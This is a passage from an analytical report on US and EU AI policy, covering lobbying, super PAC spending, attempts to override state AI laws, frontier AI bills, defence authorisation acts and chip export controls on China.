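But limits on use and limits on development aren't entirely separate. To get "minimal refusal rates", the Pentagon would need a developer to train or adjust a model to refuse less often. A law requiring developers to train their most capable models to refuse dangerous requests would conflict with that demand, unless it exempted military systems.

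## Lobbying and the fight over AI regulation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over one company's contract, but AI laws affect many companies at once. In the United States, paid lobbyists must report who hired them and which subjects they raised with Congress or the administration. They don't have to report which side they took, so their reports are better evidence of who cares about AI policy than of who opposes regulation.

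### Who lobbies on AI

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counts the federal lobbyists whose House lobbying reports mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres between 2020 and 2025. It was written for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants Congress to regulate AI. There were 3,570 such lobbyists in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 in 2022. Nine in ten of the 2025 lobbyists named AI itself. A single mention in the year was enough to be counted, so a hospital lobbyist who brought up AI once counts as much as someone who worked on nothing else.

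Because many lobbyists have several clients, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted every pairing of a lobbyist with a client, and found 6,110 for 2025. Companies and their trade groups account for 82 percent of these pairings. The 57 defence industry clients account for 259, about 4 percent.

Public Citizen did not separate out AI firms that sell to the military, but its list of the biggest clients allows a rough estimate. Eight technology companies on the list sell to the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies: Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google, Scale AI, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia.

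| Clients | Lobbyist–client pairings, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 57 defence industry clients | 259 | 4% |
| Eight large technology firms with some military or intelligence work | 354 | 6% |
| All other clients | 5,497 | 90% |

The last row includes some military suppliers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, with no more than 28 lobbyists each, and probably many firms with a small government contract. Even if technology firms with some defence work had four times as many pairings as these eight, they would make up less than a quarter of the total. The last row also includes the US Chamber of Commerce, which had the most AI lobbyists of any client (91), the tax software company Intuit (51) and Walmart (28).

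Defence contractors mostly seem to lobby for orders. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, analysed their filings in an article that Truthout republished as *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. Lockheed Martin's filings listed AI in the same line as hypersonic missiles and the F-35 fighter. The shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls mentioned its AI product alongside submarines and destroyers. Torch.ai, a small data company, lobbied on the AI provisions of the annual defence authorisation act. OpenSecrets also found that AI lobbying had grown more slowly in defence than elsewhere. This is good evidence for the budget claim, but it has little bearing on the restraint claim, because asking Congress to fund an autonomous boat is different from asking it not to regulate chatbots.

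The newer defence firms are spending much more on lobbying than they used to. *The Business of Military AI* (2026), a Brennan Center report by Toh and Ayoub, puts Palantir's lobbying at $4.4 million in 2025, about double its 2020 spending, and Anduril's at $1.7 million, about triple. Lockheed spent $11.7 million, slightly less than in 2020, though OpenSecrets puts the figure at $15.7 million. Palantir spent about $4,900 on lobbying per million dollars of defence revenue and Anduril about $1,900, while Lockheed spent roughly $240 per million dollars of sales to the Defense Department. The newer firms' higher spending relative to revenue fits companies whose investors are counting on future orders. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that nine AI companies with Pentagon business raised their lobbying on defence from about $650,000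 to $7.7 million a year over a decade.

Searching the records for phrases misses some lobbying. A data centre company can write "energy infrastructure" on its form, and a contractor can leave the lobbying to a trade group. The Chamber of Commerce represents arms makers as well as retailers, so some of its 91 lobbyists may have been speaking for defence firms, but the records can't show how many.

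### Campaign money on both sides

Much of the AI industry's campaign money goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

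The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic is one of its main backers.

Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier AI. When Bores ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target but did not elect an opponent of regulation.

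*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed the election commission's records up to late October. Only 5 percent of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to a summary of the analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke the disclosure rules. Any count of who paid for what is therefore incomplete.

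In November, Leading the Future lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most. It had put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network had backed in the closest races also lost. But it was a bad election for Republicans generally, so their defeats are weak evidence of how AI affected the races.

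Some of Leading the Future's donors have defence interests. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has invested in Anduril, and another supporter, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. But Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state AI rules, and a state law on chatbots, for example, doesn't affect Anduril's drones. The donors' civilian investments explain that aim better than their defence interests do.

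OpenAI and Anthropic both signed Pentagon agreements in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then funded the campaign against state AI rules, while Anthropic funded the campaign for stronger ones. If defence contracts made AI companies hostile to regulation, the two should have been on the same side. The comparison is imperfect because Brockman was spending his own money and Anthropic had lost its Pentagon work before the primaries, but Anthropic already supported regulation while it had that work.

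### Regulation as a danger to the country

Companies use two security arguments against regulation, which writers often treat as one. The first is about the Pentagon's procurement rules. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, believes that "the West has empirically lost deterrence" against China, and he blames excessive regulation and bureaucracy. In 2023 he told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that the Pentagon should get more comfortable with the looser "other transaction" agreements. Andreessen Horowitz has complained that start-ups are building what soldiers need, "but the current system locks them out".

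The second argument is about rules for AI in general. In its March 2025 submission to the White House for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI said that burdensome state laws on American developers could benefit China. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group launched that November, promised to "fortify our nation's security in the AI race against China". Its members include Google, Meta, ExxonMobil and the electricity company Duke Energy.

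The Brennan Center argues that the national security argument against AI regulation is working. In Toh and Ayoub's account, companies present AI as the difference between winning and losing a war, and themselves as its only possible suppliers. Officials who fear falling behind China then treat safeguards as delays. Ayoub told the Bulletin that leading AI companies were "framing too much regulation as a national security liability". The report notes that the Trump administration cut back the Pentagon's testing of major weapons and its work on preventing civilian deaths. The administration also repealed President Joe Biden's order requiring AI companies to disclose safety test results.

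The evidence is strongest on purchasing. The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 makes contractors certify their costs when there is too little competition to keep prices down. It originally covered contracts above $100,000, about $1 million in today's money. By 2018 Congress had raised the threshold to $2 million, and in 2025 it rose to $10 million. Federal law also exempts firms that don't usually work for the military from certification. Meanwhile, the number of awards made through other transaction agreements rose from about 1,700 in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion.

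Companies that sell to the Pentagon gain from these changes, but they weren't the first to ask for them. President Bill Clinton signed a law in 1994 telling the Pentagon to look for commercial products before designing its own. Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, complained in a speech on 10 September 2001 that the department's rules were driving businesses away. Both predate Palantir, which was founded in 2003. The security argument gave officials another reason to make changes that several administrations had already wanted.

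The companies would probably use the security argument when lobbying on civilian AI even without military contracts. OpenAI sent its submission three months before its Pentagon agreement, although it was already working with Anduril on defences against drones. Data centres need a lot of electricity and gas, so ExxonMobil and Duke Energy joined a coalition that talks about China. In 1987, chip makers won federal help with a security argument even though the military was a minor customer. A company with commercial reasons to oppose a law will choose the argument most likely to impress legislators, and national security has long impressed them.

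Contracts might still make the argument more persuasive by giving executives access to officials and credibility on military needs. In 2025 the army commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as reserve lieutenant colonels to advise it on AI. A former Anduril director became under secretary of the army, and Andreessen now sits on the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board. But Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had similar influence without depending on Pentagon sales. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Congress wrote more than 100 of its recommendations into law in 2021.

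Supporters of regulation also make a security argument, so legislators hear that the country will be in danger whether or not they regulate AI. When Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill in June 2026 to regulate frontier AI, her statement began with the threats AI poses to "our national security, our safety, and our workforce".

### Does it persuade voters?

Tanglis and O'Grady say that years of polling show overwhelming public support for regulating AI. Most people support sensible rules when a question mentions no drawback, so a question with a trade-off is more informative. In 2025 Gallup asked such a question for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded to promote American leadership in technology. Eighty percent of adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if these slowed development, while nine percent wanted the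 government to put speed first and accept fewer rules.

That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of losing a race has turned the public against regulation. But a survey that asks everyone the same question can't show whether a warning about China would change people's minds. To test that, researchers would have to give the warning to a random half of the sample and compare the answers. The warning might be more persuasive in a crisis. Bartels found that voters' alarm over Iran and Afghanistan in 1980 led Congress to spend more on arms.

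Voters have had a more direct say on AI data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, Stan reports. These votes were about local concerns such as noise and electricity bills, and few people near a planned site will think of it as part of the country's defences. But if the security argument persuaded many voters, data centres ought to have won more than one of these votes.

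Leading the Future also seems to have doubted that it could persuade voters, since it put most of its general election money into safe seats, where persuasion would hardly affect who won. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. The security argument may not need to persuade voters, since it is aimed mainly at legislators and officials.

### Overriding the states

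Because Congress has passed no general AI law, states have passed their own. AI companies and their allies have asked for a federal law that would override them, which is known as preemption. In the first big attempt, in the summer of 2025, Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans tried to put a freeze on state AI rules into President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

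Republicans tried again with the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that they were circulating new language. If the security argument and the defence constituency were as strong as the thesis suggests, a defence bill should have been the ideal place for it. Trump and leading Republicans in Congress supported the idea.

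Preemption failed anyway. MeriTalk reported that it met strong resistance from both parties, and the compromise text that the House Armed Services Committee released in December left it out. The bill did provide for an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to produce long-range forecasts, according to Fox News.

The White House and Republican leaders pushed for preemption. Defence contractors had little to gain from it, since state laws on chatbots and training data hardly affect their sales to the military. The armed services committees had a reason to keep it out of their defence bill, whatever their members thought of AI. The bill is valuable because it always passes, and a provision that divides both parties could end that. If that was part of why they kept it out, their attachment to the bill helped protect state AI regulation. This fits poorly with the permanent war economy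 thesis, which expects the defence constituency to protect the companies.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 to try to stop states from regulating AI. A president can use an order to threaten states with lawsuits or lost funding, but it can't override their laws as an act of Congress can.

### Two bills on frontier AI

The next attempt offered federal safety rules in return for overriding state laws. On 4 June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave alone laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to a document from Trahan's office, the bill would displace a California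 law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. The draft would write the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law.

In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plans would have to cover how a company keeps its models from being stolen and whether a model used inside the company could evade oversight. Independent auditors would check the largest developers twice a year. The maximum fine would be $1 million a day. A full year of maximum fines would equal about 0.5 percent of Anthropic's annual sales at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

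Safety groups disliked the bargain. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed preemption. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that unions and consumer advocates also objected and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

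If the Pentagon or the defence contractors took a side, they did so quietly. They had little reason to do more, since the heavier duties fall on large developers of frontier models, and neither Palantir nor Lockheed Martin is one. Judged by the five conditions above, the limit would not have hurt the suppliers that depend on defence income.

The draft's sponsors also represent areas where defence interests should be influential. Suhas Subramanyam represents the Virginia suburbs west of Washington, which have many contractors and the world's largest cluster of data centres. Scott Peters represents San Diego, one of the navy's main home ports. Both supported federal rules for frontier AI at no obvious risk to defence jobs in their districts, though two members are too few to generalise about Congress.

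In July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a measure for audits and transparency reports. Developers' duties, including reporting serious safety incidents, would vary with their size. The bill is meant to set uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Franklin said it covered only "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models.

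The bill then moved slowly. In August, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill the following month and add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, 11 other or related AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

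Such delay is normal. Most bills fail without anyone blocking them, and this one came a few months before an election. The public dispute was about preemption, between companies that want one set of rules and people who want states to stay free to add their own. Both sides assume that somebody will regulate frontier AI.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, which could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. If investors were reacting to the result, they did not expect the industry's contracts or its security argument to protect it from the new Congress.

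### The defence bill for 2027

The armed services committees have been much more active on the military's own use of AI. MeriTalk reported that the House Armed Services Committee approved its defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 by 44 votes to 12 on the day Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. One of its subcommittees had proposed a framework for putting new AI models into service quickly and a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to a committee text.

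The Senate committee went further. Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, which has one of the country's largest missile factories, added a provision to keep humans in charge of decisions to use lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also covered the committee's work. Four months after Anthropic lost its Pentagon business for insisting on a limit in the same area, senators who oversee the Pentagon were writing one into law.

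Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy after disagreements about the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. This counts against the iron triangle thesis. But the committees' limits apply to how the Pentagon uses AI and would not reduce what it buys. Requiring a human to approve each strike may even increase sales if it makes officers and the public more comfortable with the systems.

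Others tried to use the bill for wider purposes. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include stronger safeguards on safety, ethics and the law. Some senators wanted an antitrust exemption for AI, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Antitrust law can block agreements between rival companies, so an exemption could matter to developers who want to cooperate on safety. Other disputes concerned chip exports and a Senate proposal for Pentagon oversight of frontier models.

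By mid-October the full House and the Senate committee had passed their versions of the 2027 defence authorization bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The House text of 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has nine divisions. They include a water projects law and a forestry law, so Congress was still willing to attach unrelated measures. None of the nine is devoted to regulating AI, although the last, "Other Matters", could cover almost anything. The research provisions include a trial of automated data security for AI systems and autonomy requirements for unmanned ships, both of which apply to the military's own equipment.

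### Europe's exclusion for the military

The European Union's AI Act is the kind of general AI law that Congress has not passed, but it does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private firms working for an army as well as the army itself.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. A firm that sells one system to both hospitals and armies must follow the Act when it sells to the hospitals. If an army uses a civilian product for targeting, the Act doesn't govern that use, but the developer keeps its civilian duties. The exclusion therefore does little for the makers of frontier models, whose customers are overwhelmingly civilian.

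The EU passed a demanding AI law in 2024 but exempted military uses, which looks like good evidence that defence interests obtain exemptions from laws but don't stop them. American experience is similar so far. The Pentagon fought hard for "any lawful use" terms in its own contracts, and contractors sought looser purchasing rules, but neither led the campaign against state AI laws.

The EU's treaties explain the AI Act's military exclusion more simply than lobbying by arms companies does. They leave national security to the member states, so a law that regulated their armies would have invited a legal challenge. The Act's preamble cites this division of powers and adds that international law is a better place for rules on weapons. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, already left out purely military systems. National governments then widened the exclusion to cover defence and national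 security, although the European Parliament wanted a narrower one. The governments were protecting their own armies and intelligence services, which makes them more like Melman's state managers than like contractors protecting their profits.

The European case also doesn't show what defence interests would have done without an exclusion. The first draft already exempted military systems, so defence ministries and contractors never had to decide whether to oppose the whole law. A better test would be a US bill that applied the same safety rules to a frontier model whether a bank or the Pentagon was using it.

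## Export restrictions on chips and models

Export restrictions should be easier to achieve than a slowdown or regulation, because the defence constituency has reason to support them. But the United States has repeatedly tightened and loosened its controls on AI chips since 2022, and companies that want to sell to China have been mainly responsible for the loosening.

### Four years of chip controls

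The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, runs the export controls. Its October 2022 rule requires licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, the machines needed to make the chips, and many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Without the provision on foreign factories, the rule would have missed most of the chips designed by Nvidia, the market leader, whose main manufacturer is in Taiwan.

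Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers. BIS restricted these with a second rule in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. BIS (2023) justified the second rule as restricting China's ability to "modernize its military capabilities". The rule also applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. According to Wise, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, BIS had to confirm this in May 2026 because later changes had left it unclear.

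The broadest rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. It also contained the first American control on frontier models, covering their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026, including the category for model weights.

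President Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly in 2025. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration halted chip exports to China in April and let Nvidia resume selling the H20 three months later. In December, Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

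The formal rule followed in January 2026. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences, but it now promised to consider each application individually. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets several conditions: sales must not delay American customers' orders, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and a seller may ship China at most one chip of a given model for every two it ships to American users.

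The November 2026 rule tightened controls instead, requiring a licence for chips going to any data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Those companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not buy. The threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. Sellers also need licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the customer is American.

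| Date | Change | Effect on sellers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines going to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to weaker chips and to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, covering chips worldwide and some model weights | Tighter, but dropped in May |
| April 2025 | Halt to H20 sales | Tighter |
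| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| January 2026 | H200 licences considered case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on rented computing; licences for five more countries | Tighter |

### Two defence bills

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 gave Congress its first chance to overrule the president on chips. The Senate's version included the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have made chip companies serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied against it in Washington in early December 2025, and negotiators left it out of the final act. They kept a measure restricting American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies.

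The next attempt began in the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls. Its chairman, Brian Mast of Florida, introduced the AI Overwatch Act to let Congress block chip sales to rival countries. According to Roll Call (2026), the committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, although David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had publicly opposed it. Committee members had added a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China. The bill also angered many of Trump's supporters, who thought it undermined his authority, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

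In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), Mast called AI chips "the cutting edge of warfare" and accused Nvidia of seeking to sell millions of them to what he called Chinese military companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. Twenty experts had made the same military argument in July 2025, when they wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asking him to stop H20 sales. They included former security officials such as Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser.

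In July 2026 House members added the AI Overwatch Act to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, along with the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smuggling, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports the Chinese government's objection. By September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). When Xi Jinping visited that month, Senate Democrats pressed Trump not to bargain the controls away (*AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, Roll Call, 2026).

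Nvidia failed to keep the three bills out of the defence act. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last legislator whose approval the sponsors needed, and he agreed on 3 December to include them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The ban on Blackwell sales would last at least 18 months instead of the two years the House committee had wanted.

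The armed services committees were willing to include chip controls in the defence bill a year after they had kept preemption out of it. Both parties supported the chip measures, so including them was unlikely to stop the bill from passing. That support predated the November scandal over Huang, although International Business Times' *Bipartisan Efforts To Restrict Chinese Access To Advanced AI Tech* (2026) reports that the scandal increased it.

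### Huang before the Senate

The scandal concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Investigators wanted to know whether any of the chips had gone on to China. Huang also had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom some officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He resigned in November 2026 and returned as chief executive less than two weeks later.

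On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia had been much less willing to accept this in 2025, when it called Anthropic's accounts of smugglers hiding chips in a fake baby bump and among live lobsters "tall tales".

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, and said he had not believed that Alice Huang was a spy. A Justice Department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. But Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told investigators he had questions about Huang's motives over Megaspeed, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim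 Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

Huang argued that selling abroad benefits the United States because the world then builds its AI on American technology. He also said America should always get the most advanced chips first, the principle of the GAIN AI Act, which he had opposed a year earlier. He could reasonably defend his opposition by saying that Nvidia already did this without a law.

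Senators from both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee. Scott wanted the door to China "slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren said Huang had spent years boosting profits at the expense of national security, and asked why the government had let him. The senators did not learn how many chips had reached China. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who favours tighter controls, considers this the most important question.

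### Friends in the executive branch

Nvidia has done better when a few officials decide in private than when legislators have to take a public position. It won the H20 and H200 decisions from the Trump administration but lost a committee vote 42–2. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes Teter speaking to officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. Trump called Huang twice during his brief absence from the company.

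Olson's logic explains why Nvidia cared so much about the restrictions. China provided $17 billion, or 13 percent, of Nvidia's sales in fiscal year 2025, and no other American company stood to lose as much. But few districts have many Nvidia workers, so hardly any member of Congress had a local reason to defend the company. Trump's 25 percent charge may have made the government a beneficiary too, because it now earns money when Nvidia sells H200s to China.

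The November 2026 rule is the exception, since Nvidia lost that decision inside the executive branch. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Security officials may have taken the drafting away from the department that Nvidia had lobbied hardest, or the White House may have wanted to show Congress a quick response to the scandal.

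### Do defence suppliers want the restrictions?

If defence income made companies favour chip controls, perhaps to protect their customer's lead, the Pentagon's suppliers should be on the same side. Anthropic is the clearest example of a supplier that wanted tighter controls. Amodei argued for them in January 2025, six months before the company's Pentagon agreement. In February 2026 he said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is probably more than the agreement would ever have paid, so defence income does not easily explain his position. Anthropic does have a commercial motive, because Chinese developers compete with it and need the same chips.

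The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell cloud services to the armed forces, supported the GAIN AI Act. Both are among Nvidia's biggest customers, and the act would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers.

In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to ease the AI Diffusion Rule because it limited sales to friendly countries such as Poland, Switzerland and Israel. In its submission to the White House that March, OpenAI also supported easing access for democratic countries while keeping chips from China. Oracle, another military supplier, criticised the Diffusion Rule more strongly than either. In spring 2026 Nvidia signed a contract to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems, and a few months later it was lobbying against the chip provisions.

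A company's position in the chip market therefore predicts its view of export restrictions much better than its defence work does. Companies that buy chips want sales to China blocked and sales to allies allowed, while companies that sell chips want access to both markets. Mast offered the buyers roughly what they wanted. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he promised that his bill would also increase exports of American AI to allies.

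Arms makers want foreign sales too. Orders from allies can keep a production line open when the Pentagon buys less, so they also help satisfy Kurth's follow-on imperative. The State Department counted almost $319 billion in American arms sales abroad in fiscal year 2024, including those it only licensed. But arms makers don't lobby to supply China, since the United States stopped selling it weapons after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989. Nvidia does want to sell to China, the country the controls target, and this creates a conflict with the defence constituency that Lockheed Martin doesn't have.

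Lockheed also failed to overturn a ban on selling its F-22 fighter abroad, which Congress imposed in 1997 to protect the aircraft's secrets. Japan, a US ally, wanted to buy the F-22, and foreign orders might have saved the production line. Congress kept the ban, and the last F-22 left the factory in 2011. Export limits can therefore survive opposition from a major contractor, even when a production line is at stake.

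Mast compared his bill to the 1976 law under which Congress reviews arms sales. That law is a weak precedent for stopping exports, because Congress has never blocked a sale by passing a resolution against it. In 2019 both chambers voted against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump vetoed the resolutions. A fixed ban on Blackwell chips is a stronger limit than a right to object, because a president who wanted to sell them would have to get Congress to change the law.

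### How software companies beat the security agencies

Commercial sellers defeated an export control of this kind in the 1990s. At the time, the United States treated strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them, as a weapon. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, reviewed applications to export it. Companies could generally export only software with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke the encryption in the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days by trying keys on borrowed computers.

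Foreign companies could sell stronger products. A 1999 survey from George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American software companies argued that the controls cost them sales without depriving foreigners of encryption, and civil liberties groups supported the companies. In 1996 President Clinton offered to allow exports with 56-bit keys if companies built ways for the government to recover the keys, a compromise most companies disliked.

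The companies then turned to Congress. Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls on encryption exports, and by 1999 more than 250 of the 435 House members had signed on. The House's defence committee sided with the security agencies. It voted 45–1 in 1997 to rewrite the bill to keep the controls, and made similar changes by a wide margin in 1999. Goodlatte's bill never reached the floor, but in January 2000 the administration relaxed the controls anyway, allowing companies to export most retail encryption of any strength after a single technical review.

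The sides in the encryption dispute were much the same as in the dispute over chips, with security officials and the defence committee in favour of limits and commercial sellers against them. The sellers won in 2000 largely because foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere. Nvidia's supporters make a similar argument when they warn that Chinese chip makers such as Huawei will take any market that Nvidia leaves. The comparison is weak so far, because chips, unlike software, have to be manufactured, and only a few companies can make the best ones. It would become stronger if Chinese factories caught up.

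Model weights are more like encryption software because they are files, which can spread everywhere from one leaked or published copy. The Diffusion Rule exempted models whose developers had already published the weights, presumably because controlling them would have been futile. BIS still listed Clinton's 1996 order on encryption exports among the legal authorities for its January 2026 rule on the H200 chip.

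### China restricts its own industry

On 16 October 2026 China's government also published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

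The draft would leave much of what Chinese AI companies do abroad unrestricted. Many of them release their models openly or sell access online, and the government would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

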